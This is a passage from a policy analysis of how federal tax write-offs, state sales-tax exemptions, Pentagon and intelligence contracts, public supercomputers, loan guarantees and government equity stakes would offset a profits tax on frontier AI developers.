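The timing of a tax rise also matters. If the company deducts everything at 21% and the rate rises to 50% in the second year, it has no deductions left to set against profits taxed at 50%. Under the ordinary schedule, it would still have had $8 billion left to deduct, and its total tax savings would have been worth $3.8 billion instead of $2.1 billion. A sudden profits tax would therefore fall heavily on income from servers that companies have already written off. It could not undo those purchases, but companies that expected the tax would have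 reason to delay new ones until the higher rate applied.

ITEP responds to the deferral objection that a company can keep renewing the delay. Wamhoff and Gardner compare the result to interest-free loans from the tax authorities. If the company buys $10 billion of servers every year, its annual tax saving shrinks because it has already used up the deductions on its older servers, and by the sixth year it pays the same tax as it would under the ordinary schedule. By then it has put off about $3.8 billion in tax, which stays deferred as long as it keeps buying servers at that rate.

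If the company's server purchases grow by 20% a year, it saves tax every year. It deducts about a quarter of each year's purchases ahead of schedule, which lowers its tax by about $535 million in a year when it buys $10 billion of servers. When growth stops, the saving fades, and if purchases fall, the company pays more than it would have under the old schedule. The tax is still due, but companies in a long building boom can postpone it for many years, and the government cannot use the postponed tax during the boom.

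### State and local exemptions

States and cities give up other taxes. The most common tax break is a sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment, and some local governments also reduce property tax. News From The States reports that 38 states offer incentives specifically for data centres.

Illinois's data-centre tax exemption is typical in what it covers. According to Fortune (2026), it applies to servers, storage, software, cooling, electrical systems and building materials for up to 20 years. The state also gives an income tax credit worth 20% of construction workers' wages. Projects with the exemption rose from six in 2020 to 27 by 2024, but the state stopped publishing the revenue loss in its annual report in fiscal 2023.

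Such an exemption can be worth more to a server buyer than full expensing under federal tax. A 6% sales tax on the $10 billion purchase would cost $600 million, which the company could deduct from its federal taxable income. At a 21% rate, the exemption is therefore worth $474 million after tax, compared with $260 million from full expensing. The exemption also helps companies that make no profit.

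The cost of data-centre tax breaks has grown much faster than states expected. Virginia estimated in 2008 that its exemption would cost about $1.5 million a year. Popular Information's *How data centers are blowing a hole in state budgets* puts the cost at $65 million in fiscal 2017 and $750 million in 2023, citing Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies. Georgia raised its estimate for fiscal 2026 by 664%, to $2.5 billion, according to a later Good Jobs First study reported by AutoInformed. In Texas the annual cost rose from $150 million in 2024 to more than $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The same article cites an estimate of $3.3 billion in tax breaks for a single $10 billion Meta site in Louisiana.

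Some economists would not call all of this a subsidy. In *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, written for the Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argues that exempting all business purchases from sales tax makes the tax system more neutral. Sales taxes are meant to fall on consumers. If a cloud company pays tax on its servers and its customers pay tax on what they sell, the same value is taxed twice. The argument is strong where every business gets the exemption, but weaker where a state exempts servers in a large data centre and taxes the same servers in a hospital or a small firm.

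Exemptions also affect where companies build more than how much they build. If Georgia attracts a data centre that would otherwise have gone to Tennessee, Georgia loses revenue without adding to the country's computing power. But when most states compete by offering similar terms, building costs less across the United States, and some projects go ahead that would have been unprofitable at full tax rates.

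### The dispute over denying write-offs

Two senators want to take full expensing away from AI data centres. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* in July. It would deny the write-off for property in any data centre that has at least one graphics processor and is used at least 20% for AI, returning owners to the ordinary depreciation schedule. Centres with a Gold or Platinum certificate under LEED, a rating system for green buildings, would keep full expensing.

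Ron Wyden's plan, set out in the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), goes further. It would end full expensing for all new data centres, along with benefits for property trusts and for investment in poor areas. It would also tax data-centre receipts at a low single-digit rate. The staff argue that the incentives are wasteful because demand is already overwhelming, and they expect the largest cloud companies to spend about $700 billion on data centres in 2026.

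The Tax Foundation, a research group that favours low and neutral taxes, opposes both plans. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson argue that the tax system should let businesses recover their investment and then tax the profits, which is the logic of a cash-flow tax. Denying the write-off to one kind of building would push money towards other assets or towards data centres abroad. They also cite research showing that most of the benefits of new technology go to people other than the inventor.

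Warner's bill would raise an estimated $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036. The yearly figures support the deferral argument. The government would gain $6.9 billion in 2027 but lose money from 2034, because companies would then be taking deductions that full expensing would have given them earlier. The estimated long-run loss to the economy is less than 0.05%.

These numbers depend on how much investment the bill would reach. The central case assumes that half of otherwise eligible data centres pass the AI test and a tenth of them earn the green certificate, so the bill affects $65 billion of spending in 2027. A broader case raises the ten-year revenue to $46.6 billion. Even that may be too low, because Lautz and colleagues cite a forecast of $581 billion in capital spending by a few large US companies in 2026, though some of that pays for buildings and foreign sites that do not qualify for full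 expensing.

Critics reply that the write-off is not neutral in practice. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) compare a company that buys a $500,000 machine with one that pays a worker $500,000 over ten years. The first company deducts the full amount at once, while the second deducts the wages year by year. The comparison is weaker if the buyer pays cash, since each company then deducts its costs when it pays them. It holds if the buyer borrows, because the company then deducts money it has not yet repaid.

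Borrowing can turn the tax into a subsidy. Suppose a company borrows $100 at 8% and buys equipment that brings in $108 a year later, so the project makes no profit. The company deducts $100 now and saves $21 in tax. A year later it owes $22.68 in tax on the $108 but saves $1.68 by deducting the interest, a net payment of $21. In effect, the government has lent it $21 for a year without interest. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* argues that the tax system encourages companies to finance data centres with debt in this way and increases financial risk. Congress already limits interest deductions for large companies, which reduces the problem without removing the write-off for equipment.

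The two sides disagree most about whether data centres would be built without tax breaks. Matthew Gardner writes on ITEP's *Corporate Taxes* page that there is "no evidence whatsoever" that AI companies need the breaks to build them. Some opponents of new taxes agree, including Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, quoted in Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. He expects the data centres to go up "without all the subsidies" and would end them before adding taxes.

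Evidence on earlier write-offs is mixed. In a letter to the Joint Committee, Warren cited research finding that bonus depreciation, as this kind of write-off is known, had "little effect on overall U.S. business investment". Bares and colleagues report investment elasticities that suggest a larger response. Neither finding comes from a period when companies were competing for scarce chips and electricity. If supply limits the number of data centres, a tax break mostly raises the profits of companies that would have built them anyway, or the prices their suppliers charge.

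### Companies with profits and laboratories with losses

The large cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, have big profits from advertising, software or retail, so they can use a deduction immediately. Google, Meta and others in the group are also frontier developers. For these developers, z, which is the value of deductions in the model of a developer's spending, is close to 1.

Ramzanali's five big recipients collected $75 billion in tax breaks in 2025, while the specialist laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic owed no federal income tax for deductions to reduce. The laboratories can carry their losses forward, but waiting erodes the advantage of an early write-off. If a laboratory buys the $10 billion of servers itself and first has taxable income in the sixth year, full expensing gains it almost nothing. By then it has accumulated $10 billion of deductions under either full expensing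 or ordinary depreciation.

A laboratory that rents its servers can still benefit if the cloud provider passes on its tax saving as lower rent. At a 21% tax rate, a provider that can write off its servers immediately needs about 3% less rent than one on the ordinary depreciation schedule to earn the same return. If the tax rate rose to 50%, the provider with the immediate write-off would need the same rent as before to break even, while the one on the ordinary schedule would need about 9% more. How much of the saving reaches the laboratory depends on competition between providers, and a provider can keep it when compute is scarce.

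The Warner bill would apply to any property in an AI data centre, including servers that laboratories rent, so it would raise costs even for companies that pay no income tax. It would slow AI investment more broadly than a tax on model developers' profits, but the effect would be small at today's rate.

### The reliefs and the four questions

These reliefs are large relative to a profits tax, at least while companies are building. The four companies in the table had $414 billion in US profit. Raising their tax rate from 21% to 50% would bring in another $120 billion if all of that profit were taxed. But they paid only about $18 billion in tax after about $10 billion of research credits, which implies taxable income of roughly $132 billion. The higher rate would bring in about another $38 billion on that base. Congress could avoid this by taxing the profits that companies report to shareholders,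 as the minimum tax was meant to do, but it would have to resist the same exceptions.

Only some of the money pays for additional development. Full expensing lowers the cost of new servers, and the research credit lowers the cost of new experiments. Tax breaks for past spending lower neither cost. They include the $67 billion for past research and a further $16 billion that companies expected to claim on equipment they were already using before the law passed, according to *Corporations to claim $16B from retroactive GOP tax break, federal report says* (2025). These tax breaks can speed up AI development only at companies that are short of cash, and Alphabet and Microsoft are not.

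Whether the firms that pay a profits tax also benefit from the relief depends on which firms are taxed. Google and Meta already receive billions of dollars in relief, while Anthropic and OpenAI get little from the federal write-offs, apart from cheaper compute, until they make steady profits. State sales tax exemptions benefit firms more evenly because they lower the cost of equipment whether or not its owner has income.

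None of these reliefs is a response to a tax on AI profits. Virginia's exemption dates from 2008, and Congress passed the current write-offs a year before the Sanders and Casar bills. Faler notes that lawmakers did not design the write-offs for the AI boom. Most of the value of these reliefs is therefore not strictly an offset.

The write-off is worth more to a developer as the tax rate rises. In the model, where both the prize and the state benefit are taxable, raising the rate from 21% to 50% leaves the effective prize at $120 billion if the developer can deduct everything at once. On the ordinary five-year schedule, the effective prize falls from $116 billion to $107 billion. Legislators who want a profits tax to slow AI would therefore also have to deny or delay the write-off, while those who only want revenue from very profitable companies have good reason to keep it.

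## Defence and intelligence contracts

Governments support AI developers by buying from them as well as through the tax system. In the United States, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, does almost all of this buying. It signed agreements with four frontier developers in the summer of 2025 and with eight AI, chip and cloud companies in May 2026.

Unlike a subsidy, a contract gives the government something for its money, so the developer gains only what remains after the cost of the work. A contract is closer to a subsidy if the government pays more than a commercial customer would, funds research the developer can reuse in other products, or helps the developer win other business.

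### Types of contract

Under a fixed-price contract the supplier receives an agreed sum whatever the work costs, so it keeps any savings and bears any overrun. Under a cost-based contract the government repays the supplier's costs and often adds a fee. In a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the form used for much of American war production in the 1940s, the two sides set that fee in advance. A cost-based research contract can reduce how much the developer pays for an extra dollar of research, provided the research falls within the contract. Under a fixed-price contract the developer pays for that dollar itself.

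The Pentagon's 2025 deals with frontier developers are other transaction agreements, which let it buy prototypes outside most ordinary procurement rules. If the department held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, US law also lets it award a production contract without a new competition, so a small first agreement can lead to a much larger one.

The sums in announcements are usually ceilings, the most that the government may pay, rather than obligations, the money it has legally committed so far. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, found that contracts priced order by order account for most of the potential value of federal AI contracts. Under such a contract, an agency can order far less than the ceiling allows.

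### The awards of 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI had signed its agreement a month earlier. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows for combat, intelligence and office work, with a model carrying out a series of steps under little supervision. According to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet*, each agreement had a two-year window.

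The public record shows much smaller commitments. The Pentagon valued its agreement with OpenAI at $200 million and committed $1,999,998 at the start, according to its announcement, reproduced on HigherGov, a database of federal contracts. By the end of March 2026 the commitment was still about $2 million, although the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026) found that the Pentagon paid Anthropic only $2 million in 2025.

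| Agreement | Ceiling or stated value | Committed or paid |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Pentagon prototype, June 2025 | $200 million | $2.0 million committed by March 2026 |
| Anthropic, Pentagon prototype, July 2025 | $200 million | $2 million paid in 2025 |
| OpenAI, US Cyber Command, October 2025 | $3.5 million | $3.5 million committed |
| Anthropic, State Department, February 2026 | $19,000 | – |

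The figures come from HigherGov and Bloomberg Government, and the dash means neither lists an amount. Classified orders would not appear in these records, so the true totals may be higher.

More of the terms became public in September 2026, after The Intercept, an investigative news site, sued for the documents. The Pentagon released more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) reports that all four agreements provide for the company and the military to exchange information. The prototypes were to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". An amendment of 27 February 2026 to OpenAI's agreement adds that the company will place engineers within the military to help staff use its system, including in combat commands. The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight",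 which the Pentagon blacked out completely. Biddle found no such section in the documents for Google and xAI.

In one of the released documents, the Pentagon asks for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning a model that seldom declines an instruction. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI agreed. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, that appears to accept the version containing the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed agreement omits it. The company also says its contract rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

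These terms suggest that much of the work is adapting existing models to military use. The CDAO described its approach as "commercial-first", and engineers stationed with military commands are not training the next general model. The developer may still learn something useful from the data and experience, but the documents contain no estimate of its value.

### Classified networks and the Pentagon's portal

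On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put the technology of eight companies on its classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's two most restricted security levels. It was unclear at the time whether all eight were already authorised to operate at those levels, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026).

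The Pentagon did not publish the value of the agreements. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Warren (2026) complained that the department had given "virtually no details" of the contracts except that they allowed all lawful operational use. She asked for the full terms, the reasons for choosing each company, and why the list included Reflection, which had not yet released a model.

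Unclassified work runs through GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The department planned it for more than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors, and more than 1.3 million people had used it by May 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August 2026.

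A system can have many users without being used heavily. One official told DefenseScoop in September that the portal had no programming interface, that he could not build agents with it, and that it did not work inside his email. He said that with a personal Claude subscription at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. If developers' revenue depends on how much people use their models, such limits reduce it.

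Federal buyers have also obtained very low prices. In 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to government agencies for $1. In September 2026 OpenAI and the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, announced a multi-year deal for federal, state, local and tribal governments. The deal waives the usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and halves usage charges, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). The waived fee is worth $180 million a year for every million users. Developers probably offer these discounts in the hope of later sales, but at first the benefit goes from the developer to the government, the reverse of a subsidy.

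### Intelligence agencies

Intelligence spending is harder to trace. The United States publishes its total intelligence budget each year but not most of what the agencies buy. According to the journalist Jack Poulson, Anthropic has worked with the Central Intelligence Agency and Australia's Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023. OpenAI's agreement with Cyber Command, the military's command for cyber operations, is one of the few related deals with a public price. HigherGov lists it at $3.5 million for one year of training on an AI platform.

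Larger secret contracts may well exist. They could count as backing even if the public never learned of them, because a developer plans around what it knows about its own customers. But anyone who cites secret contracts to argue that a tax would fail has no public evidence that intelligence agencies pay frontier developers sums comparable to the tax, although there is also no way to rule this out.

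### What the federal totals count

Denford and colleagues counted 1,743 new federal AI contracts from September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under them, about 8% of their potential value of $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for 1,319 of the contracts and 98.9% of the potential value.

Obligations grew rapidly even after allowing for the longer period of the new count. In the previous count, they came to $675 million over about 20 months, or roughly $400 million a year. In the latest, which covers about 30 months, they averaged $2.9 billion a year, about seven times as much.

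The count includes every contract whose description contains "artificial intelligence" or "AI". It misses classified work and cloud contracts that include access to a model without mentioning it, and it picks up contracts in which AI is a small part of a larger project. The total can also vary greatly depending on which field of the record a researcher uses. HigherGov lists the potential value of OpenAI's prototype agreement as $1,999,999, a hundredth of the sum in the Pentagon's announcement.

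The total also does not show how much money reaches frontier developers. Large established vendors hold most of the contract value, while 87% of the firms have only one or two contracts. A defence contractor may build a system around Claude or ChatGPT and pass part of its income to the developer, but the federal record lists only the contractor. The breakdown by industry does not show the developers' share either, because the sums that Denford and colleagues give for the two main industry codes cover only about 5% of the obligations. The known payments to OpenAI and Anthropic are in the millions, while the total is in the billions.

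### The contracts beside a profits tax

Anthropic's published accounts show an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so a 50% tax would take $1.25 billion. The figures from before its amended filing, an 11% margin on $16.8 billion of revenue, would put the tax at about $0.9 billion. A $200 million contract ceiling spread over two years comes to $25 million a quarter, or 2% of $1.25 billion. At the company's 15% margin, the profit from that work would be less than $4 million a quarter. The four contract ceilings total $800 million, which is less than either estimate of Anthropic's tax for the quarter.

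The developer would need far more business to make up for the tax, which would take $5 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. If the government also taxed the profit on its own contracts at 50%, the developer would need another $10 billion of pre-tax profit a year, or about $67 billion in annual sales at a 15% margin. Selling access to an existing model may bring a better margin, since the developer has already paid for the training. But even if the work cost nothing, the developer would need $10 billion in annual sales, more than three times the annual obligations under all the contracts that Denford and colleagues counted.

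Contracts are growing fast, but even another sevenfold increase would leave a developer's profit from them small beside the $5 billion. Annual obligations would reach about $20 billion, and a developer that won a quarter of this and kept 15% as profit would earn $750 million a year before tax. Private profits may also have grown by then. But a developer deciding whether to build a model looks many years ahead, and a war or a crisis with China could raise military demand far beyond the present trend.

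A first contract can also bring in other business. A company with security-cleared staff and approved systems for one classified network can compete for work on others. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, large corporate clients often take high-stakes public work as a sign that a supplier is reliable. The report also describes OpenAI's partnership with Amazon's cloud division, which lets OpenAI reach agencies that already use Amazon's systems. The profit from this additional business could exceed the profit on the first contract, although a profits tax would apply to it too.

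Contracts matter more to companies that specialise in government work. Palantir, a data-analysis company, supplies the military's Maven Smart System, which runs on models from other developers. Palantir does not build frontier models, so a tax limited to frontier developers would not apply to it. Large defence budgets could therefore raise Palantir's profits without offsetting much of a tax on Anthropic or OpenAI.

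### Anthropic's exclusion

Defence business also depends on accepting the government's terms. Anthropic was the first developer with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, through a partnership with Palantir. Anthropic had relaxed its rules for national-security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

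In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to write permission for "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software. The same day, OpenAI completed an amended agreement with the Pentagon. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies from hostile countries. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

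Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and the courts have disagreed about it. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation made under one of them, ruling that it was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's ban and an order by Hegseth that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

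On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

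Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its systems, but Lin's ruling still protects the company from the wider ban.

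*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said on 10 September that the military had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other developers and would move the rest by the end of the month. He said that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. The switch nevertheless took more than six months, and Biddle cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude in its bombing of Iran despite Hegseth's ban. A supplier that takes this long to replace has some bargaining power until a replacement is ready.

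In court filings, Anthropic put the possible losses far above the $2 million it had received directly in 2025. Its executives expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue immediately and said that hundreds of millions of dollars of Defense Department business were at risk in 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. These are a litigant's estimates, but they suggest that the direct contract payments understate what military demand was worth to the company, perhaps because much of the business came through partners such as Palantir.

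Anthropic's total sales kept growing after it lost the Pentagon as a customer, though the exclusion may have slowed that growth. Quartz reports that the number of clients spending at least $1 million a year more than doubled after February. Downloads of Claude rose 51% over the weekend when OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal.

Hegseth put the company in more serious danger by trying to cut it off from military contractors, which include Amazon, one of its biggest partners. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Bloomberg that such a ban would be "a death blow". In the model of a developer's spending, losing a contract reduces the state benefit G, but a ban would also reduce R, the much larger profit from private customers. The government can therefore put more pressure on a developer than it could by cancelling contracts alone.

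A developer that knows this will discount the value of future government purchases, so those purchases will restore less of the incentive that a tax removed. The conditions in Anthropic's case concerned how the military could use a model and did not require faster development. A government that wanted more caution could use the same leverage to demand safety tests before buying.

### Effects on the pace of development

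Much of the work adapts finished models, so the contracts speed up development mainly by leading developers to expect later sales. If the Pentagon regularly buys the newest models, each developer has a reason to keep its own up to date. Michael said in September that relying on a single supplier was a mistake because that supplier's model might fall behind the frontier.

The Pentagon now buys from several suppliers, so a company close behind the leader still gets some of the reward. In Gan's model, that would make companies race less hard to be first.

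The contracts are spread unevenly among the companies that a profits tax would cover. Google, OpenAI and xAI have both the 2025 agreements and access to classified networks, while Anthropic would pay the tax without the Pentagon's business. Backing for its rivals might even weaken Anthropic's own incentive if they used the money to get ahead.

None of these agreements was a response to a tax on AI profits. The Pentagon signed the first a year before Sanders released his bill, and officials said the later ones were meant to meet military needs and secure several suppliers. Cost-based contracts would not automatically refund a new profits tax, because federal procurement rules have long barred contractors from reclaiming federal income and excess profits taxes. A developer could still negotiate a higher fixed price, or better terms in a prototype agreement. If the Pentagon paid more for comparable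 work after Congress had passed a tax, or seemed certain to pass one, that would be evidence of an offset.

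## American public compute, loans and equity stakes

The federal government can also make AI development cheaper or less risky without buying anything from a developer. It pays for supercomputers, lends money for power plants and chip factories, and owns shares in a growing number of companies. Announcements of this support often combine public and private money, so the headline figures are a poor guide to how much a frontier developer receives.

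### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science, by executive order on 24 November 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) states that the country is "in a race for global technology dominance" and compares the programme to the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department is to connect its supercomputers with commercial cloud services, federal scientific data and AI models. The order provided no money, and carrying it out depends on what Congress appropriates.

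By July 2026 more than 15 agencies were contributing a total of over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The money pays for research on topics such as childhood cancer, the electricity grid and the design of weapons components. The Energy Department selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19, GovCon Wire reports.

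Most of the funding for the department's projects comes out of its regular budget, according to IFP, a Washington think tank, though the 2025 tax law added $150 million for civilian work and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency. The administration's 2027 budget request includes $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers. According to FedScoop, it would also cut the department's Office of Science by 13%, to $7.1 billion. That cut of about $1.1 billion is nearly as large as the supercomputer funding.

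Developers may also benefit from using federal scientific data. The department has made agreements with 24 companies, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. Trump's order required the energy secretary to write rules on who may own and sell what partners develop under the programme. If those rules let a developer train commercial models on the data, the benefit could be large, but it would be hard to value because such data has no market price.

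### Who pays for the machines and who uses them

The Department of Energy's largest AI computer will be Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A smaller machine called Equinox will have 10,000. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) promises "shared investments and shared computing power", but the partners did not announce who would own the machines or how they would divide the cost. For a similar pair of computers with AMD chips at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, an official told Reuters that the companies would provide the capital and the machines, which the department would host and both sides would use.

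A $1.2 billion request would support seven AI supercomputers at two laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum* shows that Congress gave no money in 2026 to the new office responsible for the supercomputers.

If renting a Blackwell chip costs $3 an hour, Solstice and Equinox would provide about $2.9 billion worth of computing by running all year. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute alone in the third quarter of 2026, so even a year's exclusive use of both machines would replace less than two months of that spending. The department intends them for scientists, who may train "new frontier models and reasoning models for open science" on them. It does not plan to compete with private data centres on size, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, quoted by GovCIO, said the government would not "build the new biggest machines".

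Academic researchers can also apply for computing time through the National AI Research Resource pilot, which the National Science Foundation opened in 2024. Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies donate some of the pilot's resources, so some of the support goes from industry to the public sector. Tech Policy Press reports that the administration's 2027 budget request would cut the foundation's funding from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion.

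### Private projects with official help

Trump announced the data-centre project Stargate at the White House in January 2025, but its funding is private or foreign. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle planned to invest $500 billion over four years with other backers, including an Abu Dhabi state investor. Trump offered help with permits and electricity, not federal funds. Counting Stargate as public spending would therefore overstate American state backing many times over.

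In July 2025 the Energy Department also chose sites on its own land in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina where private companies could build data centres and power plants. If the companies pay a market rent, the land is not a subsidy. Faster permits and power connections may be worth more to them than the land, and these speed up development whatever the tax rate.

### How a loan guarantee lowers the cost of capital

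With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower cannot. Suppose that lenders want an expected return r, that the borrower defaults with probability d, and that lenders then recover a share q of the loan. They will charge an interest rate i such that

(1 − d)(1 + i) + dq = 1 + r

If r is 4%, d is 5% and q is 40%, the interest rate without a guarantee is about 7.4%. With a full guarantee, lenders bear no risk and charge 4%. On a one-year loan of $10 billion, the borrower saves $337 million in interest, while the government faces a 5% chance of losing $6.4 billion, an expected loss of $320 million. The borrower can save more in practice, because lenders usually want extra compensation for risk. The government pays nothing unless the borrower defaults, although American budget rules require agencies to record the expected loss in advance.

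In the model of a developer's spending, a loan guarantee works like a cost subsidy on each borrowed dollar. Saving 3.4 percentage points a year for five years is worth about 13% of the loan at a discount rate of 8%. In the example with no deductions, a developer that borrowed every dollar under such a guarantee would have an effective prize of about $80 billion at a 50% tax rate, compared with $70 billion without it. This restores a little over a third of what the higher tax removed. A guarantee also lets a company borrow more, which matters most if the company is short of finance.

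Federal programmes lend mainly to suppliers of power and chips. The CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chip-making, allowed up to $75 billion in loans and guarantees. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. If the loan's interest rate is two percentage points lower than that of private debt, Constellation saves $20 million a year. It probably keeps most of that saving, because Microsoft agreed in 2024, before the loan, to buy the reactor's power for 20 years. The White House asked for a further $3.5 billion in its 2027 budget for power plants that can run around the clock.

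### OpenAI and the federal "backstop"

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the possibility of extending such guarantees to AI chips at a Wall Street Journal event. She said a government "backstop" could lower the cost of financing the chips and let the company borrow more against them. Hours later she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, but confirmed that it had discussed federal loan guarantees for building chip factories. The Statesman recalled that remark when the talks about government stakes became public. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout.

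The episode produced no guarantee, but on the assumptions above, a guarantee on $100 billion of data-centre debt would save borrowers about $3.4 billion a year. A guarantee on roughly $150 billion of debt, a sixth of Anthropic's spending commitments, would save $5 billion a year, as much as a 50% tax would take from the company at its recent profits. The government could therefore offset a profits tax far more easily with guarantees than with research grants or shared computers.

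Lenders may also charge a large developer less interest if they expect the government to rescue it, even without a formal promise. Sacks's statement was meant to discourage that expectation. A government that owned shares in the developer would find it harder to keep denying that it would rescue the company.

### The Intel stake

The Trump administration's best-known shareholding is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government converted $8.9 billion in CHIPS Act grants into about 435 million shares, or 9.9% of the company. The price was $20.47 a share, according to the business site American Companies. The holding is passive, and the government took no seat on the board.

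Whether a share purchase is a subsidy depends on the price. If the government pays P for a fraction a of a company worth V, the subsidy is P − aV. At a fair price it is zero, because the owners give up shares worth as much as the company receives. Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day the deal was announced, so the government paid $8.9 billion for stock worth about $10.8 billion. The owners lost more than the difference, because Intel had expected to receive the money as grants, without giving up any shares. For the owners, replacing the grants with a share purchase worked more like a tax than a subsidy, although the grants had come with conditions that Intel might not have met.

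Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reports that Intel's shares had gained nearly 400% by July 2026, amid a broad rally in chip stocks. The government's stake was then worth more than $40 billion on paper.

Some of that gain may come from official help. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Patterson and Mallaby discuss a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, to promote Intel as a supplier. Such calls cost the Treasury nothing but could be worth billions of dollars to a manufacturer that needs customers. They are also evidence that a government with a passive stake in a company may still actively promote it.

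By July, Jonathan Hillman of the same council had counted 30 such investments, including the one in Intel, worth $26.7 billion in total. The Commerce Department also agreed to give nine companies working on quantum computing, including IBM and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, $2.013 billion in return for shares, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026). The plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the Intel deal argue that Congress must authorise the government to own part of a listed company. A House bill would create a framework for such investments.

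Hillman applies two tests to these deals: the industry should be strategically important, and private investors should be unwilling to fund it. Mallaby doubts that even quantum computing passes the second test, since Google spends heavily on it. Frontier AI clearly fails it because developers have raised so much private money, so a government stake in them is hard to justify as industrial policy.

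### OpenAI's offer of 5%

OpenAI proposed to give the government shares rather than sell them. Altman had raised the idea with Trump in early 2025, and in April 2026 the company published a plan for a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI. Trump said in June that partnerships between the companies and the public would be "a beautiful thing". Fortune (2026) reported that estimates of the possible stakes then ranged from 1% to 5%.

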